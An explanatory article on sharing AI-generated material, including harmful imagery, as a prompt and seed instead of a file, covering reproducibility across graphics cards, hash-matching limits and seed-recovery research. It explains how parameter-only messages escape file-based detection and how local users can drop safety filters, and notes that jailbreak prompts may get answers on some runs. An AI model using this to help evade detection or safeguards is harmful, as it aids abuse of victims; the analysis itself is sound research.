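# Harmful AI outputs shared as prompts and seeds instead of files

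## What is sent when someone shares a prompt and a seed instead of a file?

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text, sound or code, usually from a written description called a prompt. Many image models also start from a number, called a seed, which fixes the random choices the program makes as it produces the picture. Entering the same prompt and seed into the same model will often produce the same picture, or one very like it. People can therefore share a picture by sending the prompt and seed instead of the file, and the recipient can use them to make the picture again.

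Hobbyists share prompts and seeds to show one another how they made a picture. This becomes a problem for police, courts and online services when the picture is harmful, because much of the law on harmful material, and most of the tools that detect it, deal with files, and no file of the picture is sent.

### Two messages

A harmless picture is enough to show the difference. The web page Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, on which the company describes one of its smaller image models, includes sample code for a picture of a cat with a sign. One person could send a friend that picture as an attachment. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three bytes of colour per pixel, it comes to about 3.1 million bytes before compression, and the friend can open it on any phone. Or the sender could type this:

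> Model: FLUX.2 klein 4B Base, 16-bit. Software: Diffusers. Prompt: A cat holding a sign that says hello world. Height: 1024. Width: 1024. Guidance scale: 4.0. Steps: 50. Seed: 0, with random numbers generated on the graphics card. Input image: none. Add-on file: none.

The text takes up fewer than 300 bytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the uncompressed picture. A phone can display it too, but the friend will see only a few lines of writing. To see the cat, the friend must already have:

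- The weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. This model has 4 billion of them, and at two bytes each they fill about 8 gigabytes. The part that converts the prompt into numbers comes on top of that. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B*, the file listing of a sister model, it takes up another 8.05 gigabytes.
- Software that runs the model, here a free library from the company Hugging Face, and a graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory. Some gaming cards have that much. (The library can park idle parts of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is how 16 gigabytes fit.)
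- Any add-on file the sender used. An add-on file is a small file that adapts a model to a particular subject, person or style; the common kinds go by the names LoRA and embedding. The cat needs none.

The short message works only because the friend had already received many gigabytes of data, by another route and perhaps for another purpose. If the sender used an add-on file, the friend needs that file too, though it is not a file of the picture.

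### What each part does

The prompt is the text that tells the model what to produce. The seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Most current image models are diffusion models, which begin with a grid of random noise and remove the noise in steps until a picture is left. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, write the whole process as one line:

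*I* = *D*( *M*<sub>θ</sub>( PRNG(*s*), *p* ) )

The random number generator (PRNG) turns the seed *s* into the starting noise. The model *M*, with weights θ, then cleans up that noise, guided by the prompt *p*. It works on a compressed version of the picture, typically a 64 by 64 grid for a 512 by 512 pixel image, and the decoder *D* expands the result into the finished image *I*.

The seed sets the starting noise for the picture and contains no description of it. Seed 0 gives the same noise for a cat as for a lighthouse, provided the picture size and software are the same. Many pictures fit the prompt "a cat holding a sign", and the seed determines which one the model produces. Mächtle and colleagues point out that one prompt with two different seeds can give pictures that look entirely distinct to a person.

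The settings are the remaining choices, such as the image size, the number of cleaning steps and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the result. The model version identifies which set of weights to use, because a model with the same name but newer weights counts as a different θ. The prompt, seed, model version and settings together are called the generation parameters. Text models work similarly. They usually pick each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random, and a seed can fix those picks.

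In theory, the generation parameters fully determine the output, but in practice the machine also matters. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducible by Seed?* that an exact rerun gives the same image, but generating it in a batch with others or on a different type of graphics card usually changes it.

Recording generation parameters is common and even recommended. IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for the information stored in photo files, added four fields for AI-made images in version 2025.1. They hold the AI system's name, its version, the prompt and the prompt writer's name. None of them is for the seed, so a photo editor who fills in all four has recorded how someone made the image, but not enough to make it again.

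### Whose computer runs the model

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that developers cannot recall the weights once they are released, and that users can study them, change them and remove safeguards on their own machines. A message like the one above can keep working because the recipient's copy of the weights will be the same next year as it is today. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) dates a step-change in misuse to the release of open diffusion models in 2021 and 2022, after which people without technical skill could misuse them too.

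A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The provider sees each request and can change or retire the model at any time, so a shared prompt and seed may stop reproducing the original output. Replicate, a hosting service, lists one image model with a version code and fields for the prompt, size and seed. By default, the service also expands and "optimizes" the prompt before generating anything, so the model may not receive the words the user typed. Other services offer no seed for many models. Runware says in *Seed*, a page of its documentation, that roughly half of its image and video models accept one.

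Hosting a model also gives the host a chance to intervene. Black Forest Labs says it may filter prompts, uploaded images and outputs on its hosted services. For people who download the 4-billion-parameter model, the company supplies filters and encourages their use. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters out, and nobody else sees the request.

### How close the copy has to be

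The phrase "the same picture" is too loose for this subject because it can mean any of three things. Two outputs are bit-identical if they match in every pixel or character. Conde and colleagues test images for this by comparing the decoded pixel values one by one. A near-duplicate differs in some bits, but a person would recognise it as the same image or text. For example, two pictures might show the same cat and the same lettered sign, with only a few whiskers in different places. An equivalent output is a different image or text that does the same harm as the original or, if the material is harmless, serves the same purpose.

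Suppose somebody generates a recipe card with a drawing of a cat at a stove above ten lines on how to make pancakes. A friend tries to recreate the card and gets a different cat in a different kitchen, above ten lines that are worded differently but give the same ingredients and steps. The friend can still make the pancakes, because the recipe doesn't depend on the exact wording. But if the friend wanted that particular drawing, because it is the one on the wall of a favourite café, the attempt has failed, since only a bit-identical copy or a near-duplicate would do.

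Harmful outputs divide in much the same way. The gravest kind is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which some laws and older judgments call "child pornography". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to have it removed, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026*. That remains a relatively small share of all the reports the charity handles. Passing on a particular AI-generated image requires a bit-identical copy or a near-duplicate, but the harm does not always depend on one particular image. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that this imagery often draws on the faces or bodies of real children. A child whose face is used this way is no better off if the recipient's computer produces a different picture of them.

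The same is true of sexual images of real adults made or shared without their consent. The first two levels matter if a victim wants one notorious picture gone, but any convincing fake can humiliate that person.

With dangerous text, the third level is nearly always enough. Weapon-making instructions work equally well when reworded, as the pancake recipe did. Abusive text varies more, since a threat can frighten in any phrasing but a forged letter may depend on its exact words. Malicious code is like the weapon instructions, because two programs can share hardly a line and still steal the same passwords. A seed is therefore useful for passing on a known image, but it adds little for someone who wants working instructions and may need only a good prompt and a suitable model.

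Only model outputs have generation parameters. A photograph taken with a camera has no seed, and the older problem of harmful photographs being shared as files continues.

### How services recognise a known file

The main way to find known illegal images online is hash matching. Software computes a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known illegal files. The software only checks whether a number is in a database, as the charity IWF explains in *Separating fact from fiction on the technology used to detect child sexual abuse*. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes the two forms of hash matching in detail.

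A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash, which engineers call the avalanche effect. Comparing hashes is a stricter test than bit-identity as defined above, because it covers the whole file and not only the picture. Two people could generate the cat with every pixel equal and still get completely different hashes if their software stored a different date in each file.

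A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes an image or alters it slightly. In Ofcom's simplified example, software turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The 25 digits in a row are the hash, here 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. To compare two such hashes, the software counts the digits that differ. If a small crop changes two squares from dark to light, the distance is 2 out of 25, or 0.08. The operator sets a threshold ε in advance, and an image counts as known if its distance *d* from some hash *h* in the database satisfies *d* ≤ ε. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Services use more robust perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, and PDQ, which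 Meta released as open source in 2019.

Perceptual hashing can find many near-duplicates, though Ofcom warns that editing an image can defeat the match even when a person still sees the same picture. It is not designed to find equivalent outputs, because it compares how images look rather than what they show. Ofcom gives the example that two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

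Both forms of hashing need a file to hash and a list of known material to compare it with. Such lists exist for CSAM, terrorist content and intimate images that victims have submitted. Someone who sends generation parameters sends no file. A service that carries the message about the cat has only a few lines of text, and a hash of that text would have no relation to the hash of the picture.

This affects British border checks as well as online services. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), officers who reasonably suspect a traveller of carrying CSAM can require them to unlock a phone or laptop. A scan of about 15 seconds then compares its contents with a police database of millions of known files. The factsheet says the scan will miss criminal material that is not yet in the database. A device that holds only prompts, seeds and a general-purpose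 image model contains no picture for the scan to compare. Once the recipient generates the image and uploads it, it can be matched if the original is already on a list of known files and the new copy is close enough to it. If the image stays on the recipient's own computer, it may never be checked.

Before the recipient generates the file, a law or a service might act on the message, the model, any add-on file or, if the model is hosted, the request, which its provider can read. Whether the message counts as an "image" depends on how each statute defines one, and the model may have many lawful uses.

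## Do the same prompt and seed bring back the same output?

The same prompt and seed usually produce the same image, down to the last pixel, on the same computer with the same setup. On a different graphics card, or on a server that handles several requests at once, the recipient is more likely to get a near-duplicate, or with some models a visibly different picture. A language model can also give dozens of different answers to one prompt, even with every random choice switched off. These differences usually come from slight variations in the model's arithmetic, since the seed gives the same random numbers each time.

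### From seed to picture

A diffusion model learns from pictures to which its developers have gradually added noise until only noise is left. It learns to estimate that noise so that software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the software starts with the seed's grid of noise and removes the noise in steps. The random number generator follows a fixed calculation, so the same seed always fills the grid with the same numbers. The open-weight model Stable Diffusion 3.5 needs 65,536 of them for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. In each step, the model estimates the noise in the grid, and a rule called the sampler removes some of it. The software often does this 30 to 50 times before the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

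Whether the cleaning involves any further chance depends on the sampler. In a form equivalent to the one Mächtle and colleagues use, each round of cleaning is:

*x*<sub>t−1</sub> = *μ*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>, *t*, *p*) + *σ*<sub>t</sub> *ε*

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the grid with *t* rounds still to go, *p* is the prompt, and *μ*<sub>θ</sub> is the cleaner grid computed from the model's estimate. The last term adds a fresh grid of noise *ε* with strength *σ*<sub>t</sub>. Some samplers, including plain Euler and the usual form of DDIM, set *σ*<sub>t</sub> to zero. The original sampler, DDPM, adds fresh noise, as do the "ancestral" samplers, such as Euler a, and those with SDE in their names. These samplers can still repeat a picture exactly, because a seed can fix the fresh noise too, but only if the software draws its random numbers in the same order. A message that leaves out the sampler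 may therefore fail to bring the picture back. The message about the cat could omit the sampler because the Diffusers library loads a default one with the model.

That message did specify where the random numbers came from, which matters because PyTorch, the software library underneath most image programs, uses one generator on a computer's main processor and another on the graphics card. Seed 0 can therefore give two unrelated grids.

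A wrong seed changes a picture more than a wrong detail in the prompt. Mächtle and colleagues took 1,000 prompts and changed either the seed or one phrase about style. They measured the difference between the resulting pictures with LPIPS, which compares a trained image-recognition network's responses to two pictures and gives 0 if the pictures are identical. The typical distance was about 0.7 when they changed the seed and 0.4 when they changed the style phrase.

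### Why the order of addition matters

Two people can start from the same grid and end up with different pixels because computers round numbers. Many image models calculate in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store above 1 is 1.0078125, so any value in between is rounded to one or the other.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 to show what follows from this. Adding the two small numbers first gives

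(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078125.

Starting with the 1 gives

(1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027 = 1,

because 1.0016 rounds down to 1, and then 1.0027 does the same. With 32 bits per number, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers, though not for every sum. The effect grows with the number of terms. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, includes a test with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Shuffling them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals.

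A graphics card splits long sums into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. How it splits them depends on the type of card and on how much other work it has. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch because this is faster. Batching can change how the card splits a sum, and therefore the order in which it adds the same numbers.

### Six image models, alone and in company

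In November 2026 Conde and colleagues measured how much this matters for pictures. They tested six models on three types of Nvidia card: the RTX A6000, the RTX 6000 Ada and the H100. Four are diffusion models. The other two, Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro-7B, are autoregressive, meaning they build a picture one small piece at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence.

For each prompt, the researchers generated the image alone, repeated that run as a check, and then generated the image in a batch, usually with seven other prompts. Finally, they replayed a batch exactly. They kept the prompt, seed and starting noise the same throughout. Every replay was bit-identical to the original, for every model and number format in the test, so the outputs did not vary by chance.

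Batching, however, changed the output. The researchers used SDXL, a popular diffusion model, to make 2,504 batched images from 100 prompts in bf16 precision. None was bit-identical to the image that the same prompt and seed produced without batching.

To measure how far apart two pictures were, they used LPIPS and an older score, the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares a small window *x* of one picture with the same window *y* of the other:

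SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2*μ*<sub>x</sub>*μ*<sub>y</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub>)(2*σ*<sub>xy</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)] / [(*μ*<sub>x</sub>² + *μ*<sub>y</sub>² + *c*<sub>1</sub>)(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>² + *c*<sub>2</sub>)]

The *μ* terms are the average brightness of each window, and the *σ*² terms measure its contrast. *σ*<sub>xy</sub> is large when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows, and the small constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> prevent division by zero. The whole picture's score is the average over all windows. Identical pictures score 1, and pictures with unrelated patterns score close to 0.

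The table shows average SSIM scores, in bf16 unless noted otherwise. The batch results come from the largest runs, which used 100 prompts. The last column compares an RTX A6000 with an RTX 6000 Ada.

| Model | Bit-identical in a batch of 8? | SSIM, alone against batch | SSIM, one card against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 0.876 | 0.987 (in fp16) |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | None | 0.875 | 0.970 |
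| FLUX 3 Klein | None | 0.999 | 0.699 |
| HiDream-O1 | All | 1.000 | 0.913 |
| Emu3.5 | None | 0.598 | Not measured |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 0.418 | Not given; no image identical |

Janus-Pro scored even lower, 0.229, in an earlier run, but that run used only ten prompts. The choice of prompts also lowers the scores. Many were for checkerboards, stripes and brickwork, where small numerical changes show most easily. Such pictures can get a low SSIM score even when they look alike. If every brick in a wall moves half a brick sideways, the score is low, though most people would call it the same wall. Janus-Pro's lowest score in that run, 0.080, was for a brick wall. Portraits and street scenes might score higher.

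### What the recipient gets

Bit-identical reproduction is realistic for hobbyists, who mostly generate one image at a time on their own graphics card. Every model in the study exactly reproduced images generated this way, in a batch of one. Conde and colleagues tested this only on their own machines, but two people with the same card, software, weights and settings should get the same pixels.

An exact copy is unlikely if the graphics cards differ. The researchers compared 302 pairs of SDXL images from the two cards, many of them repeats of the same prompts, and found no identical pair. The images were near-duplicates, though, with an average SSIM of 0.987 and colour values that differed by about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody would notice that difference by eye, but it is enough to change a cryptographic hash.

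Even if batching has little or no effect on a model's images, changing the graphics card may. In bf16, batching changed none of the HiDream-O1 images, but in a separate test of the same model, a different card changed all of them. Batching barely changed FLUX 3 Klein's images, but they scored only 0.699 when compared between the two cards. FLUX 3 Klein is a later relative of the model in the cat example, so a friend with a different card might well get a noticeably different cat.

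The low scores for Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro mostly fall under the third level, equivalent output. Conde and colleagues judged that in most cases the batched image differed from the one generated alone but fit the prompt just as well. Images containing numbers were the exception. For example, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when the prompt was run alone, but put wrong or garbled digits on it when the prompt was run in a batch.

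The number format also affects whether a prompt and seed reproduce the same image. People often run an 8-bit version of a model because it fits on a cheaper card. HiDream-O1 was very steady in bf16, but its average SSIM fell to 0.686 under batching in the 8-bit format fp8. Even two 16-bit formats can produce different images. None of the images Janus-Pro generated in bf16 matched those it generated in fp16, which keeps slightly more digits, and the average SSIM was 0.263. The cat message specifies "16-bit" but not which of these formats to use.

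A careful sender could close most of these gaps. Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the batch size, number format and graphics card along with the prompt and seed. In their tests of diffusion models, the other prompts in the batch made no difference, so the sender would not need to know what other users were asking the server for. Increasing the batch from one image to eight had a far larger effect than increasing it from eight to 32.

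Repairing the software is harder. In SDXL, the first difference appeared in an operation that shrinks the grid inside the model, and in Janus-Pro in one that rescales numbers between layers. Correcting a single operation did not stop batching from affecting the process. The researchers suspect that batching affects autoregressive models more because each piece of the picture depends on the pieces before it. Janus-Pro generates 576 pieces per image, and one early change can alter the rest. A diffusion model revises the whole grid at every step, which may let small errors even out.

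### From a picture back to its seed

Someone who has only the picture can often work out its seed. The starting noise leaves a faint trace in the finished image, and Mächtle and colleagues wrote a program, SeedSnitch, that looks for it. The program converts the picture back into a grid *z*, generates the noise grid *ε*<sub>s</sub> for a candidate seed *s*, and calculates the average squared difference between them:

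MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*z*<sub>i</sub> − *ε*<sub>s,i</sub>)²

where *n* is the number of values in each grid. The right seed gives a clearly smaller difference than any other, so the program can simply try them all.

That is feasible because there are so few. PyTorch's generator on the main processor uses only the last 32 bits of a seed. A user may type in a much longer number, but the software can produce no more than 2<sup>32</sup> different grids, about 4.3 billion. An exhaustive search took 140 minutes for each image on two server processors, which comes to

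4,294,967,296 seeds ÷ 8,400 seconds ≈ 511,000 seeds per second.

The program reaches that speed by first comparing only an eighth of the values in each grid, then looking more closely at the best candidates.

The 95 per cent success rate comes from an easier test than the exhaustive search. Mächtle and colleagues collected 895 images from CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated pictures along with their prompts and seeds. For each image, the program had to pick out the true seed from among 100,000 wrong ones, and it succeeded for 95 per cent. The researchers think people had edited the remaining images or made them with another kind of generator. They ran the exhaustive search on 50 images they already knew came from the vulnerable generator, and it found all 50 seeds.

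Some programs make the seed even easier to find because they choose it from a small range. The reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks from only 100,000 seeds. In tests on that software, SeedSnitch found the right seed in all 1,000 trials, taking about 85 seconds each time.

A seed alone doesn't reproduce a picture, but it helps recover the prompt. The method also requires knowing which model made the picture. Given the seed, a second program, PromptPirate, spends about an hour trying combinations of style phrases and keeps those that bring its own image closer to the target. The results resembled the originals more than those of three rival methods, but weren't exact copies. Removing the prompt and seed from a picture before posting it therefore only partly protects its maker. The same comparison could be used to check whether a given seed produced a given image.

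Mächtle and colleagues propose replacing the generator with the cryptographic generator ChaCha20 and using 256-bit seeds. At the speed above, trying every such seed would take around 10<sup>64</sup> years. Drawing the noise would take about eight times as long, but that step accounts for less than 0.04 per cent of the time needed to make a picture. Users could still recreate a picture from a shared seed. The change would not affect images already online. Hugging Face, which maintains Diffusers, told the researchers that it planned no immediate change.

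### Why a language model's answer changes

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service assistant with four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 63.7, 20.2, 14.2 and 1.9 per cent. The probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45.3 per cent at a temperature of 2.

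Most software uses greedy decoding when the user sets the temperature to 0, which means it always picks the most likely token. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the seed makes no difference. Otherwise, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. In the example, a number below 0.637 leads to looking up the order, and one from 0.637 to 0.839 leads to escalating the case. The seed fixes the draws, so the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same text.

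But the probabilities can change. Suppose the seed produces a draw of 0.638, which makes the model escalate the case. If rounding raises the first probability from 0.637 to 0.640, the same draw makes the model look up the order instead, and the rest of its text follows from that choice. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in four language models as they varied the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly did. The text is therefore most likely to change where the model has several reasonable ways to continue.

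Greedy decoding can also return different outputs for the same prompt, though in principle it shouldn't. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

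The same prompt and seed can produce different answers depending on how busy the server is, which the user can't see. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, and the graphics card splits up its sums differently depending on the size of that batch. A common explanation is that the card's many parts work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects that explanation for this case, because repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one card gave exactly the same result each time.

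The company rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers so that they always add in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels (a kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics card), all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. A job of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built a deterministic mode on the same work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Providers can therefore make answers repeatable if they accept the delay.

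### The same text on another card

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem for one type of card only. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of card, two or four cards at a time, and three batch sizes. In one case, a model wrote "know" in one set-up, where that word had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In another set-up it wrote "have", which had a probability of 46.65 per cent against 46.64 per cent for "know".

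In models that reason at length before they answer, a single changed word early on can have large effects. When one such model worked on competition mathematics in bf16, its accuracy varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all of this variation. Since 32-bit weights need twice the memory, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which mostly stores the weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32.

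LayerCast makes rounding errors small, but it leaves the order of addition to each card. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order itself. Their system, ReproFuse, chooses how to split a sum purely from the size of the task, and it avoids the card's specialised matrix circuits, whose rounding differs between generations. They tested three models on four sets of problems, on three types of Nvidia card:

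- With ordinary bf16 software, between 31 and 100 per cent of the problems in each of the 12 tests led to different text on at least two of the cards.
- LayerCast cut this to about half of one per cent at worst, and to zero in seven tests.
- ReproFuse brought it to zero in 11 tests. In the twelfth, one problem still came out differently, because of a part of the model that the system does not yet cover, and even there the final answer was the same.

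ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The largest model in these text comparisons had 8 billion weights, and the researchers have not tried cards from other makers.

Longer texts are more likely to change. If each token has a probability *p* of coming out differently on another card, the chance that a text of *L* tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>. With *p* at one in 10,000, a note of 100 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of changing, and a text of 10,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance. More precise arithmetic lowers *p* but never makes it zero. Cooper and colleagues found near-ties at every scale they examined, so ten times the precision gave about a tenth of the changes.

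Variation between runs hardly matters for most harmful text, since instructions work as well in other words. It could matter to someone sharing a jailbreak prompt, which is written to make a model produce what its safeguards should refuse. The model also begins a refusal one token at a time, so if answering and refusing are almost equally likely, the same prompt could get an answer on one run and a refusal on the next.

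### Hosted models and downloaded weights

With a hosted model, the provider, not the user, decides how to batch requests, which graphics cards to use and what number format to run. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that a seed usually cannot remove the variation in output these choices cause, even where the service accepts one, but that people who run their own system can control some of it.

Replicate rewrites prompts by default for one image model, and software can also add text that the user never sees. Cooper and colleagues found this on their own machines. The standard template for one of Meta's Llama models inserts the date into every prompt, so the prompts changed when tests ran past midnight. That change alone made it look as if the hardware had changed the answer to up to 37.6 per cent of the problems in a test.

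When a provider replaces a model's weights, an old seed may still produce the same starting noise, but the new weights will turn it into a different picture. The model's name may stay the same, leaving the sender and recipient unaware of the change. The provider can also withdraw the service, as Hatta notes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Once the provider retires a version and nobody outside has its weights, the shared prompt and seed can no longer reproduce the original output, even approximately. The prompt may still be useful, because a successor might produce an equivalent output from it if its safeguards allow the request.

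Downloaded weights do not expire, but the software and hardware that run them become outdated. Thinking Machines cautions that the same calculation may return a different value with another version of PyTorch or another graphics card. Someone who keeps the weights, the old software and a working card of the same type should be able to make the identical picture in ten years. On a newer card, going by results from Conde and colleagues, the same SDXL weights would probably produce a near-duplicate, while the same FLUX 3 Klein weights might produce a visibly different picture.

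## Is the content in the prompt or in the model?

A message containing the prompt and seed for a picture of a cat is thousands of times smaller than the picture. The model's weights supply the rest of the information, such as what a cat looks like and how fur catches the light. The message only selects one picture from all those the model can produce. The amount of information each contributes varies from one output to another and can be measured in bits.

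### The shortest message that works

Suppose two people have the same weights, software and hardware, so that a given message always produces the same output. The description length of an output *x*, given a shared model *M*, is the length of the shortest message that makes the model produce it:

*L*(*x* | *M*) = min { |*m*| : *M*(*m*) = *x* }

Here |*m*| is the number of bits in the message *m*. People can rarely be sure they have found the shortest message, but any message that works sets an upper limit. The cat picture's message has fewer than 300 bytes of eight bits each, so its description length is below 2,400 bits. Someone without the model would also need about 16 gigabytes of weights, including the part that converts the prompt into numbers. That is as much data as 5,000 uncompressed pictures the size of the cat picture.

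Most large files cannot be reproduced from a short message, because there are far more large files than short messages. A 300-byte message has 2400 bits, so there are 2<sup>2400</sup> possible messages of that length, or about 10<sup>722</sup>. Each gives one output, so they can produce at most that many different files. A one-megabyte file has 8 million bits, so there are 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible files of that size. At most one in 2<sup>7,997,600</sup> of them can be produced from a 300-byte message. A better model might change which files these are, but it cannot raise this limit.

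Most of those files would be meaningless static, but even the possible photographs far outnumber the possible 300-byte messages. A picture of a beach with 10,000 pebbles, each light or dark, has 2<sup>10,000</sup> versions, and at most one version in 2<sup>7,600</sup> can have its own 300-byte message.

Accepting a near-duplicate doesn't help much. If the recipient doesn't mind a tenth of the pebbles being the wrong shade, each output can stand in for up to about 2<sup>4,690</sup> beaches. All the messages together then cover at most 2<sup>7,090</sup> beaches, still a tiny fraction of the total. But if any pebble beach serves the purpose, the prompt "a pebble beach" is enough.

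So most particular photographs cannot be reproduced from a short prompt. A picture that the model generated always can be, however detailed it is, because someone has already made it that way. People can therefore share an AI-generated image as a prompt and a seed, but they nearly always have to send a file to share a particular camera photograph. The exceptions are photographs that the model has memorised and those whose subject is stored in an add-on file. In both cases, the recipient gets the missing information from the model or the add-on file.

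### Web pages made of prompts

Engineers have tried using prompts to deliver ordinary web content. *The Small World Web of AI* (Zilberman and Jackson) describes a prototype built at the University of Oxford whose server sends web pages with prompts in place of pictures, and the visitor's computer generates the pictures. When the two machines connect, each signals whether it can generate content. If the visitor's machine can't, the server generates the pictures from its stored prompts and sends them as usual.

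The researchers tested the prototype on a page of 49 landscape pictures from Wikimedia Commons. A model that describes images wrote a prompt of 120 to 262 characters for each picture, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated new pictures from the prompts. This cut the data sent from 1,400 kilobytes to 8.92, a factor of 157. The new pictures kept the meaning of the originals but were not identical to them, so they were equivalent outputs in the terms used here. They would be good enough for a travel blog that needs a mountain lake, but useless to someone who wants to see a particular lake.

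The saving depends heavily on the size of the picture. Zilberman and Jackson allow at most 428 bytes of text per picture, whatever its dimensions. That is 19 times smaller than a typical small image file and 306 times smaller than a large one. The prompt contains no more information about the larger picture, despite its extra pixels. The 428 bytes cover the prompt, a name, the height and the width, but not a seed, so two visitors to the same page could see different pictures.

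Text shrank much less. A newspaper article went from 2,400 bytes to 778, a factor of 3.1, because the prompt has to contain the article's facts for the model to reproduce them. For the same reason, the researchers propose that website owners mark each item as generatable or unique. Unique items, such as photographs from a particular hike, would stay as files.

The method is also slow. Generating the 49 pictures took about 310 seconds on a laptop and 49 seconds on a workstation. Sending a large image uses roughly 0.005 watt-hours of electricity, while generating it on the workstation uses 0.21. Zilberman and Jackson call their results "not encouraging" for now, though they expect faster models and chips to help.

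### Prompts made of numbers

Video needs more than a matching description, because each frame has to follow from the one before. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Promptus*, found that written captions gave frames with the right meaning but the wrong layout. They therefore replaced the words with numbers. Before an image model of this kind uses a prompt, it converts the text into an embedding, which here is a grid of 1,024 by 77 numbers. Promptus skips the text and works out the grid directly:

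1. Software fills the grid with random numbers, and the model generates a frame from it.
2. The software compares that frame with the real one and calculates how a small change to each number would affect the difference.
3. It adjusts all the numbers slightly and repeats the process, up to 10,000 times for the first frame of a scene and 500 times for each later one.

The resulting "prompt" means nothing to a reader. It is also large. At 32 bits per number, the grid takes up 315,392 bytes, nearly ten times as much as the 32,768 bytes that Zilberman and Jackson take as typical for an image file of the same dimensions. To shrink it, Wu and colleagues build the grid *c* from two much smaller ones:

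*c* = *uv* / √*r*

The grid *u* has 1,024 rows and *r* columns, and *v* has *r* rows and 77 columns, so the sender transmits only (1,024 + 77) × *r* numbers, or 8,808 bytes if *r* is 8 and each number takes one byte. The sender transmits such a prompt only for certain key frames, and the recipient's software estimates the ones in between. At 140 kilobits per second, the sender can transmit about two of these prompts each second, which the software uses to produce 30 frames.

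Changing *r* shows where the detail comes from. In one scene, a lamp was the wrong colour when *r* was 4 and the right colour when it was 16. The fitted numbers could also reproduce fingers and lettering, which the model draws badly from a written prompt. Some information also comes from earlier frames, because the software mixes a little of the previous frame into the starting noise.

Wu and colleagues report that Promptus needs less than a quarter of the data that the common video format H.265 needs for the same perceived quality. They measured quality with LPIPS, on which lower scores mean a closer match. Promptus averaged 0.289 at 140 kilobits per second, compared with 0.339 at 540 for H.265. The newer format H.266 reached 0.287 at 540, so the saving against it is slightly smaller. LPIPS also favours Promptus to some extent, because its fitting process is designed to lower that score.

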